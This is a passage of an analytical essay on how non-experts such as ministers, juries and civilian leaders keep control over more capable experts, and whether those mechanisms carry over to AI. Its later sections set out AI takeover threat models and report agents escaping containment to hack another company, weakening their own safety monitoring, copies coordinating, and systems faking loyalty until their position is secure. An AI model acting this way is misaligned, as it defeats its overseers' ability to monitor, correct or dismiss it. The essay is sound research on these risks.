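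The Cold War provides some evidence against Huntington, who thought the United States needed objective control to prevail. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* reports Feaver's finding that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, the country never adopted it. Civilians habitually interfered in military matters and the officer corps became more political, yet the United States prevailed and its army never seized power. So military autonomy was not necessary for civilian control. But this doesn't show that fear of punishment kept officers obedient, since they may have believed in civilian rule.

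Feaver himself gives such beliefs a large role. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong*, says that the main norm for democracies is that civilians have the right to be wrong, and that this norm puts a strain on military professionalism. A general who is sure that a withdrawal will end badly should say so and then carry it out. The president may want to take a military risk for the sake of a treaty, and it is up to her to take it. Even if she is simply mistaken, the decision is still hers. (The norm does not cover illegal orders, which officers should refuse.)

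Harry Truman's dismissal of Douglas MacArthur in 1951 is a clear case of a non-expert keeping control over an expert. MacArthur, a celebrated general, had publicly opposed Truman's policy of limiting the war in Korea. Truman was unpopular and had far less military experience, but MacArthur gave up his command and returned to the United States.

Some people have suggested that generals should resign when they strongly object to a policy. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) describes Golby's reply that encouraging resignation would undermine the trust that makes civilians listen to military advice. He thinks it is better to ask whether officers gave candid advice before the decision. Resignations could also threaten civilian control directly, since a president who expects several generals to quit over a decision may feel they can veto it.

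Belief in civilian control may not determine what officers do in difficult cases. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, observe that senior officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. Officials can also pretend to obey. When James Jeffrey retired as the American envoy for Syria in 2020, he told the website *Defense One* that his team had played "shell games" to hide from its own leaders how many American troops were there. President Trump had won the open argument about withdrawal and agreed to leave about 200 troops, but the real number was much higher.

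Soldiers have also overthrown many governments. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts by soldiers and other insiders from 1950 to 2010, or about one per country every twenty years, given around 145 countries in an average year. They counted 227 of these as successful because the plotters held power for at least a week. Each success by soldiers fits the lasting-control claim, since the side that was better at using force wanted to end the arrangement and did.

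However, coup attempts are far more common in some countries than in others. India has had a large army since independence in 1947 and was one of the world's poorer countries for much of that time, but its generals have never tried to take over. The size of the gap in military ability can't explain this, because every army is better at fighting than the civilians it serves. Michael Desch's explanation, according to the review *Agency Theory*, is that civilian control is weakest when a country faces the least danger from abroad.

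### Juries and judges

A jury can decide a robbery case even though most jurors have never seen one and the judge may have tried hundreds. The US Supreme Court explained why in *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968). It said the right to a jury exists "to prevent oppression by the Government" and lets a defendant choose the common sense of a jury over the "more tutored but perhaps less sympathetic" reaction of a judge (quoted in Farrell and Givelber, 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*). The court did not claim that jurors understand evidence better than judges do.

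*The American Jury* (Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, 1966) compares juries' verdicts in 3,576 trials from the 1950s with the verdicts that 555 judges said they would have given. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeats the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The table gives the share of trials with each combination of judge and jury verdicts, counting half of the hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

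| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. Much of this agreement could be expected by chance, because both usually convict. In the later trials, the judges would have convicted 81% of the time and the juries convicted 68% of the time. If the juries had convicted at the same rate but at random, they would still have agreed with the judges about 61% of the time. Critics have called juries a roll of the dice, but juries agree with judges more often than chance would predict, though they still differ quite often. Agreement also varied by place, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix.

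Juries seem to disagree with judges because they demand stronger proof, not because they are confused. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements. Juries and judges differed most when the judge rated the evidence as middling. In those cases, juries acquitted 35 defendants whom the judge would have convicted and convicted only 10 whom the judge would have acquitted. Kalven and Zeisel also suggested that close cases free jurors to follow values outside the law, an idea that Farrell and Givelber re-examine.

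*Judges and Juries* (2018) points out that no data can definitively settle whether the judge is correct when judge and jury disagree. If every defendant was either provably guilty or not, one side was wrong in every disagreement, so the error rates of judges and juries must add up to at least 25% in the later trials. But the figures don't show how many of those errors each side made. Jurors might even be more capable than judges at deciding what counts as a reasonable doubt.

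Juries are a clearer example than ministers of non-experts keeping control over experts. When an American jury acquits a defendant whom the judge would have convicted, the acquittal stands. Acquitting was not always safe for jurors. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quaker preachers William Penn and William Mead, and the court fined the jurors and jailed those who wouldn't pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, challenged his imprisonment, and the Chief Justice ruled that a judge could not punish jurors for their verdict.

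A jury's control is narrow, though, and ends once it has answered one question. The judge decides which evidence jurors may hear, explains the law to them, and can set aside a conviction that the evidence doesn't support.

### What keeps non-experts in charge

No minister or juror acting alone could overpower the experts. At least five things help non-experts keep control, and most of these depend on facts about human experts that may not hold for AI systems.

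The most obvious means of control is the power to dismiss. Weber observed that a monarch can easily replace an inconvenient official because others are always waiting for promotion, and that only officials with private wealth can afford to risk their posts. The threat fails when the ruler needs the people he would be dismissing. In 1899 Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted a canal to link the Rhine and the Elbe. Conservative landowners objected, and about twenty officials who also sat in the Prussian parliament voted against it. The government suspended them, but they belonged to the class that the monarchy relied on for support, and most were soon back in office. Weber thought that only officials like these could completely and permanently block a monarch's will.

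Non-experts can also get advice from rival experts. Weber describes how rulers set up councils in which each specialist kept the others in check. A trial works in a similar way, since a juror who can't assess a fingerprint can still listen to two lawyers argue about it. This safeguard failed during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to Blom-Hansen and colleagues, John F. Kennedy favoured a small, precise air strike on the Soviet missiles, but chose a naval blockade after the Air Force told him that only a massive attack was possible. Civilian experts later found that the precise strike had been realistic. The blockade worked, and the bad information may have led to a better outcome, but it still reduced Kennedy's control over the decision.

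A leader who dismisses a general also needs other people to enforce the dismissal. The officers under the general have to stop taking his orders, and they are more likely to stop if they expect everyone else to. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups depend largely on such expectations, because soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. In July 2023 Niger's presidential guard locked up Mohamed Bazoum, the elected president it was supposed to protect. The next day the army's commanders declared their support for the guard rather than fight it, saying they wanted to prevent bloodshed. Neighbouring countries threatened to intervene but never did.

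Experts also depend on the institution they work for. A modern general doesn't own his tanks and can't pay his troops himself, and a tax official who quits can no longer collect taxes. Weber thought this separation of officials and soldiers from their equipment was central to modern government. Emperor Ferdinand II lacked this advantage in the Thirty Years' War. Albrecht von Wallenstein had raised an army for him largely on credit, and many of its colonels looked to Wallenstein for their money. When they heard in January 1634 that Wallenstein might leave, dozens of them signed a pledge to stand by him. The emperor didn't trust an ordinary dismissal to work, so he secretly removed Wallenstein from command and won over some of the officers, who killed Wallenstein in February.

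Finally, most experts accept the rules. Nobody had to threaten the official in the Royal Mail dispute with dismissal before he promised to carry out a plan he thought was poor value. But in September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a railway in Manchuria, rejected the rules. They blew up a short stretch of the line, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to conquer the region. The cabinet in Tokyo announced that it did not want to widen the conflict, but the army widened it anyway. Many of these officers despised party politicians and thought that they themselves were serving the nation better.

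These supports partly depend on one another. The threat of dismissal works only if people will enforce it, and they are less likely to do so if they don't accept the rules. A strong support can also make up for a weak one, as when the emperor's remaining influence over Wallenstein's officers made up for their general's independence. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) says that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures and voters can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. Monitoring is the weak point in most of the human cases above. Kennedy, for example, could have ordered the Air Force to prepare a precise strike, but he didn't know he had reason to.

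Many of the people in the courts, police and civil service who support a minister know more than she does. They follow her because of her office, and a cleverer person without the office couldn't call on them. This is a reply to the objection, also raised about slave owners, that someone with so much support is not really the less capable party.

### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Experts may obey a less competent superior out of fear or habit, or because they think it is right. The philosopher David Estlund explains why it could be right in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan. Estlund uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the inference that economists should have more votes if they know best which policies would work. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He argues that knowing what should be done does not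 by itself give anyone a right to make others do it.

One could repair the inference by adding the premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, but then Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. Worse, if they were powerful enough, they alone would have to decide whether it was true. Estlund thinks that expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise, and he doubts that any ranking of citizens by political knowledge would meet this standard. Educated people might share a bias that nobody has identified yet, and it is reasonable to worry about this even if they have no such bias.

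Estlund does not deny that political questions have right answers or that some people know more of them. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) breaks the argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, into steps and shows that Estlund attacks only the step from knowing the answers to having a right to rule. His defence of democracy therefore doesn't need laypeople to be competent. Critics reply that reasonable people can also object to giving everyone an equal vote, so his standard would rule out democracy as well.

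Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that deferring to an expert makes sense only if finding the right expert and following their instructions is easier than assessing the matter oneself. Patients choosing a surgeon often meet this condition. In politics, citizens either can't tell which experts to trust or have reason to trust different ones, so no expert gains authority over everyone.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, agrees that expertise is not enough to justify power. He argues instead that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, an answer to Estlund that Caplan quotes and praises in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* on Bet On It. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a man because it disliked his face, he could rightly object to being punished, even if nobody had a special right to judge him. Brennan thinks that people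 who live under an election's results can make the same complaint about ignorant voters. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he considers requiring voters to pass a test, giving extra votes to the well informed, and letting a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws but not make them.

The comparison with juries is good, and the evidence about candidates' faces suggests that the complaint is plausible. But a court can dismiss a juror for specific misconduct, whereas a voting test would exclude whole groups of citizens, and its writers could abuse it. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy, that reasonable people will disagree about who is competent and that the competent may be unintentionally biased. They then defend representative democracy as an acceptable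 kind of epistocracy, since it gives elected representatives much more power than other citizens.

Hélène Landemore challenges Brennan's side by arguing, in *Democratic Reason* (2013), that a large and diverse group can make better decisions than a few experts. Suppose a town wants to know why so many accidents happen at one junction. Three traffic engineers with the same training may all check the signals and get stuck at the same point. A cyclist, a bus driver and a shopkeeper each know less about traffic, but one of them may have noticed that parked vans hide the crossing. Landemore draws on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike.

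Voting can add to this advantage. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, more often than an expert who is right 80% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. The gain also shrinks if people make the same mistakes, as they do when they take their opinions from a party. The result about problem solvers also holds only if everyone is fairly able, wants the same outcome, and recognises a better solution when somebody suggests one. A jury or a committee can nearly meet these conditions, but a national election probably can't.

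Landemore's argument supports democracy but weakens the reply to Hinton. If a diverse group decides better than the experts, then it is the more capable party at that task, and its control over them is not a counterexample. Estlund's argument does not have this problem, because he accepts that the experts may know better and denies only that this entitles them to rule.

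## Whether the human examples carry over to AI

Yann LeCun thinks that people will control smarter machines much as politicians control smarter staff. In a social media post in 2023, when he was Meta's head of AI research, he predicted that AI systems would become more intelligent than humans and still be subservient to them. He pointed out that politicians and business leaders often employ people who are smarter than they are, but that the leader makes the decisions and most of the staff don't want the leader's job.

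LeCun argues that the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchies and evolved a drive to dominate. Orangutans are also clever but not social, and LeCun says they have no such drive. He sees no reason for engineers to build one into a machine. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* quotes his conclusion: "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member."

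### Control without ambition

A system can seek control without a drive to dominate because, as Hinton argues, control helps with almost any aim. If an AI system's only goal is to keep a company's warehouses stocked, and a manager plans to switch it off for a week in December, it has a reason to stop the manager.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, gives an example of how harmless aims can conflict. One person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the other's share.

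Grace thinks this argument covers fewer systems than people assume. It applies best to a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever scores highest on some fixed measure of outcomes. A robot that instead follows a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied. Short-term aims also weaken the argument, since someone who only wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money for lessons.

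So LeCun could be right about some designs. But customers also pay for systems that work out how to reach a goal, and Kolt describes companies now selling agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. These agents resemble the tidying robot less than the systems Grace wrote about in 2022 did.

Another reply to LeCun is that dictators often start out as somebody's staff. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, a largely administrative job that gave him influence over appointments. A few months later Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated a note urging the party to remove Stalin from the post, but the party kept him on. LeCun said only that *most* staff don't want the leader's place, and one who does can be enough to displace the leader. An ambitious subordinate also has good reason to seem content until his position is secure, so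 a leader can't learn much from how happy the staff seem.

LeCun's answer, in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, is to hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks writing the guardrails is easier than people suppose, because it is somewhat like designing laws for people. The comparison is not very reassuring, since clever people find loopholes in laws, and laws work partly because courts and police deal with those who break them.

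LeCun still compares AI systems to staff. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he describes future systems as diligent research assistants who may be better scientists than we are, and says that "we will still be their boss". Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he expects everyone to become a boss, managing agents instead of people.

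The incidents of 2026 did not worry LeCun either. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blames them on poor human oversight and system design. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said the closed environments meant to contain the agents were "leaky", and that "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If he is right, the case supports the first reply to him at least as well as it supports his own view, because agents with no wish to dominate anybody still escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems.

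In Seoul that October, LeCun gave further reasons for calling an AI takeover science fiction. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress will be too gradual for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The first reason fits awkwardly with his 2023 post, because if intelligence had nothing to do with dominance, it wouldn't matter how smart the systems were. He could say that a takeover requires both the wish and the ability, and that current systems have neither. But he also expects machines to match human intelligence in every domain eventually, and our safety would then depend entirely on their not wishing to take over.

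### Decisions people give and decisions systems take

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes two ways in which humans might lose control. In slightly simplified form, its premises are:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People will therefore probably give AI systems most of the decisions in which competence matters.
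3. AI systems will also often be able to make decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good enough at decision-making to manipulate the situation.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

Elections count against the second premise. Competence matters a great deal in a head of government, yet voters regularly choose the less competent candidate because they prefer his party or aims. People could refuse to hand decisions to AI systems for the same reasons. Grace makes a similar point about trust. Employers don't understand AI systems well enough to know what they will do in every case, which makes the systems less attractive even if they would behave perfectly. The council reasoned the same way when it hired a loyal shopkeeper instead of an expert with unknown aims.

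A defender of the premise could infer from how people vote that competence doesn't really matter in elections. But if "where competence matters" only means "where people choose by competence", the premise is true by definition.

Elections are weaker evidence about companies' decisions, because companies face stronger competition. A town with a poor mayor usually survives, and its residents may hardly notice that the next town is better run, but a supermarket that sets prices more slowly than its rivals loses customers within weeks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms which insist on strict human oversight will fall behind firms that leave decisions to AI systems. AI Impacts also allows for AI systems whose only advantage is being cheaper or faster. A hospital might let an AI system draw up its rotas because it costs a hundredth as much as the manager,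 even if it does the job no better. Voters don't choose presidents to save money, so elections are no guide to how tempted organisations will be to hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper.

AI systems already give work to less capable systems too. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) describes how leading coding tools pass parts of a job to cheaper, weaker models by default. The stronger model still decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer, so it is only delegating a task, which doesn't contradict Hinton's claim. AI systems can delegate to people as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) counts the software that assigns trips to ride-hailing drivers as an early form of this, and there too the humans are given tasks but don't make the final decisions.

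Elections don't test the third premise, which is about what a more capable system could take. They show whom people put in charge, but not what happens when someone more capable wants control of a decision that nobody gave them. Coups are better evidence, though soldiers usually take power by force and the premise is about manipulation. There is also some early evidence from AI. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Those agents made a decision about their own supervision. That is far less than taking over a government, but it is the kind of decision that matters most for keeping control.

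The fourth premise doesn't distinguish the number of decisions from their importance. AI Impacts illustrates its argument with driving, where human control may soon become rare. A driverless car makes thousands of decisions about steering and braking on a single trip, while the passenger makes one, about where to go. It would be odd to say the passenger has lost control. AI Impacts lists this kind of objection, noting that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far better than they are at something. But the objection holds only while the passenger chooses the destination. Someone who asks an AI system where to go on holiday, whom to hire and how to vote has kept the right to decide but may be deciding very little, like the minister who signs proposals she hasn't studied.

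The last premise doesn't follow from the others. Hinton's proposal for AI mothers is a plan for a good future that humans don't control. Grace adds that a system trained on human examples might end up with values close enough to ours, much as image generators learned to draw complete faces, including the nose. Nobody knows how close those values would need to be.

### A twelve-year-old on the throne

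Economists have studied delegation for decades, so their work might show whether more capable delegates are more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson used this work to criticise Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a future in which AI systems keep getting better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. For example, a policing system might reduce the number of complaints while giving people a false sense of security. In Christiano's scenario, humans would gradually lose influence over where society was heading.

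*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) interprets this as a prediction about *agency rents*, which are what a delegate gains because the principal can't see everything the delegate knows and does. If a plumber finishes a job in seven hours and bills for ten, the extra three hours' pay is a rent. A plumber who does twice as much work can pad the bill by twice as much, but the customer also gets twice as much plumbing. Hanson sees no reason why a more capable delegate should take so much more that the principal would be better off without a delegate.

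He says delegation is harder when outcomes are noisy, the delegate's actions are hidden, there are few alternatives to that delegate, or delegates can easily coordinate with one another. He does not include the delegate's intelligence among these conditions. Most of the models already assume perfectly rational delegates, and the principal's losses in these models are usually modest.

Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing more capable managers, and he suspects the child does better.

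Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, deposed him within three months and probably had him killed. *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (Armstrong, 2019) includes this case in a reply to Hanson, along with that of Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. The third example is the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest. This example fits less well because Guangxu, who came to the throne as a small child, was 27 when Cixi confined him.

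Armstrong's explanation is that economists mostly study delegation in places where courts punish a delegate who goes too far. A plumber might overcharge a customer but wouldn't seize the house, because the police would intervene. Edward V had no such authority to protect him. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions that can detect and punish abuses by powerful AI systems, and Armstrong doesn't think we can count on having them.

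As one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, a few deposed child rulers don't show that a gap in ability makes things worse. Advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. If they removed 30 out of 100 child rulers and 300 out of 1,000 adults, the rates would be the same, and the child's inexperience would seem to make no difference. Nobody in the exchange had counted how many of each were deposed. Even a higher rate for children wouldn't quite answer Hanson, who was asking whether a child is worse off with a clever regent than with a dull one.

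Another reader argued against judging by averages, because more capable delegates might make most rulers richer but kill a few of them. A kingdom can recover from one bad regent, but if a single AI system could do irreversible harm to everyone, the worst case matters more than the typical one.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, tells a similar story about choosing a delegate. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and, with no adult he can trust, has to hire someone to run it until he grows up. The size of the prize attracts many applicants. He can interview them, set trial tasks and read references, but a capable fraud will do well at all of these. Hanson's child benefits from more capable applicants only if the child can tell which are loyal, and more capable applicants are presumably better at faking loyalty.

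The most careful assessment of this dispute is *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020). Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents, and he said no. AI systems could collect ordinary rents for years, as the plumber does, and use them to build up influence, which they would later use to cause the disaster. Economists' models measure how much a delegate takes from a job, not what the delegate does with it afterwards. They would count a plumber's pay for padded hours as an agency rent, but not the harm done if he bought a gun with that money and shot the customer.

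Carlier and Davidson also consider accidents, in which an AI system does something its designers never thought of. In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a very fast catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. The usual models can't describe such a case because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the delegate. We learn little from the few models that drop this assumption, because the modeler has to add the unforeseen action by hand, and the bad outcome follows directly from it.

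Carlier and Davidson searched at length and asked several specialists, but found only two papers that model a principal who reasons less well than the delegate. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. The models' results also depend heavily on their details, so a finding about salespeople may not apply even to managers, let alone to AI systems.

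Hanson answered that every theory makes disputable assumptions, and that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is a special case. If economists have neglected unforeseen actions, he said, his critics should build the missing models. That challenge is fair, but the delegate is perfectly rational in nearly all the existing models, so they can't show what happens as the delegate becomes more intelligent. Because nobody has looked for an effect of greater intelligence, the lack of one in these models is not much evidence either way.

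Egorov and Sonin's model of dictators and their viziers does vary the delegate's ability, and in it a cleverer vizier is more dangerous. Unlike a plumber's customer, the ruler has no court to enforce his contract with the vizier. The research therefore gives some support to both sides. Very intelligent delegates seem manageable when the principal knows what they might do and someone will punish them for it, and much less manageable otherwise.

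### Larger gaps, more copies and fewer allies

AI systems might eventually be more capable than people by a much wider margin than officials are more capable than ministers, and there is little evidence about how much this matters. Grace points out that elephants don't rule gnats, but elephants have no use for gnats' obedience, so the two don't compete for control despite the large gap between them. AI Impacts notes that most colonised countries eventually became independent of more powerful ones. Those countries overcame an advantage in weapons and wealth, but probably not in intelligence.

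Grace's better argument is that humans don't owe their power to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from the other side of the world. Building the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on the project. A system somewhat smarter than any person would still be far less capable than a society. Extra intelligence also doesn't help with some tasks, such as beating a careful child at noughts and crosses.

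*Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Bowkis, 2025) answers Hinton directly with an example where the gap in capability is much larger. States and large corporations know and can do far more than any individual, yet people have mostly managed to direct them. A state is an agent in the sense used here, and no president could design a fighter jet or run a tax system alone.

Bowkis concedes that people have controlled such bodies only by getting similarly powerful bodies to act against them. For example, governments impose sanctions on one another, and the European Union passes laws to restrain social media companies. This suggests using AI systems to check other AI systems. In a proposal called debate, two equally capable systems argue against each other before a human judge. The hope is that exposing an opponent's lie is easier than getting a lie past the judge. But as Bowkis says,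 people may not be able to judge a debate between systems much more capable than themselves.

A state is also made up of people, and its officials are about as intelligent as other citizens, want roughly the same things and can refuse orders. The example shows that a large gap in capability doesn't by itself make control impossible, but it doesn't show that we could control something equally capable that isn't made up of people.

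AI systems also differ from officials because a company can copy them. Grace's hundred thousand people took decades to grow up and train, but a company with enough computers could run a hundred thousand copies of one system. So an AI system might reach the scale of a society much more easily than a human genius could.

Copying weakens the use of rival experts, one of the five supports that help non-experts stay in charge. If a minister has five independent advisers, each with a 10% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If the advisers are copies of one AI system and always make the same mistakes, that chance is one in ten. The same applies to a danger the advisers would rather hide. Copies might also find it easier to act together. Human coup plotters have to guess whether others will join them, while a copy could predict what the other copies will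 do from what it would do itself.

But copying also favours the principal in one way. Hanson listed uniqueness among the things that make a delegate hard to manage, and a system that anyone can copy is not unique. Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition between AI systems could therefore keep their rents low. AI systems also don't automatically work well together. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), an AI supervisor that hands out subtasks faces a principal's usual difficulty, because the systems below it have seen things it hasn't and may not report them truthfully.

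Whether people can dismiss an AI system depends on how much they need it. Kaiser Wilhelm II had to reinstate the officials who voted against his canal because he relied on their class, and a country might come to rely on AI systems in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues expect the option of returning to human workers to disappear early. If students think that AI will soon do the work of accountants, fewer will train as accountants, so there will be a shortage even before AI is good enough to replace accountants.

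Weber pointed out that people can be indispensable without having power. It also matters whether a country depends on AI in general or on one system. A firm that relies completely on electricity can still change its supplier. Similarly, a ministry that relies on AI could replace one system with another, as long as the new one comes from a different developer and doesn't share the first one's faults.

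Somebody also has to carry out the dismissal. When Truman removed MacArthur, other officers stopped taking MacArthur's orders. To shut down an AI system today, engineers switch off computers in a building that people guard and supply with power. If other AI systems came to run the building, the power grid and the police, a shutdown would need their cooperation. Carlier and Davidson think powerful AI systems could help enforce agreements with other AI systems. They also expect people to stop using systems that they can't hold to an agreement, but one of their readers doubted that people would notice in time. People would see no sign of a problem in a system that behaved well until its position was secure.

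Obedient machines could serve a human leader better than people do. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems that people succeed in controlling don't build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conviction. A president with an army of such machines would have no reason to fear a coup. But the public would lose a protection, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and governments know this. Replacing those soldiers with machines that obey one person could therefore weaken everyone else's control over that person.

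### Institutions that need people

Officials, soldiers and ministers also share needs with the people they serve. A health official who ruins the hospitals may end up as a patient in one. An AI system doesn't need hospitals, food or clean air, so it has one less reason to look after them. LeCun finds this lack of shared needs reassuring because, according to The Decoder, he thinks AI would not be designed to fight humans for the same resources. But computers need electricity and land, which people need too.

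Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole institutions. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these institutions can't run without people. Someone who wants a cup of coffee can get one because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned money too. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI systems did most of the work, by default much less of the money would go to people, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

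States have depended on their citizens for work, taxes and soldiers. Even autocracies need educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. As evidence of what happens without such dependence, they point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else.

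Suppose a government depends on taxes on people's work and spending for 80% of its revenue. A general strike that halved those taxes would cost it 40% of its revenue, and it would probably negotiate. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies and only 10% came from people, the same strike would cost it 5%.

AI systems could gain control without seeking it. Companies replace workers to save money, and governments automate to keep up with rivals. Voters might keep all their current rights while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Attempts to stop this shift could fail because companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying.

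Political leaders depend on many people's cooperation, and this makes their example harder to apply to AI than the size of the gap in capability does. Voters can put a mediocre politician in charge of brilliant officials because thousands of soldiers, clerks and taxpayers then treat the result as binding. If a country no longer needed those people, an election might produce the same winner, but the winner would have far fewer people to call on.

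The evidence for the forecast is limited. Oil states are at best a rough guide to states funded by AI, and Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has kept them. A country that builds such institutions before AI revenue arrives might keep them too. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a new source of revenue, but it still has human soldiers, judges and civil servants, so it doesn't show whether a democracy could also survive replacing them with AI.

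*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This criticism is reasonable for the extreme version, in which people can no longer afford food. Such a society might have trouble keeping its chip factories open, and AI progress could stall. The criticism is weaker against the milder version, in which people grow richer and lose only their influence, because prosperity would keep the factories running and give people less reason to object.

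## What this means for governing with AI

People can give away the final say over AI systems in many small steps. Voters can elect a candidate because an AI system persuaded them to. A minister can approve whatever a system drafts, and a company can let a system sign its contracts. People who want to keep the final say can learn some practical lessons from the experience of ministers, generals and kings.

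Suppose a tax office lets an AI system choose which firms to audit. The head of the office can reject any of its choices, but she knows little about spotting fraud. Like Kennedy with the Air Force, she needs a second opinion, from a system that another company built or from auditors who still do some cases by hand. Keeping those auditors would also let her dismiss the system for good, which Kaiser Wilhelm couldn't do with his officials.

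In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than having the final say. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If the audit system breaks down and nobody remembers how to find fraud, the head of the office still has the final say but can't get what she wants. They also describe control as a continuing loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. Overruling an AI system similarly requires somebody who has the right to decide, knows enough about what the system is doing, and has a way to stop or change it.

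### Persuasion as a route to power

According to the reply from politics, voters often choose leaders for their rhetoric. If rhetoric wins office, an AI system that argues better than any politician could gain a lot of influence without being on the ballot. A candidate could use it to write to every undecided voter, and whoever ran the system could choose which candidate to help.

AI systems already argue more persuasively than expert humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite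 debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
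| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching helped the debaters a little at most, even though it let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

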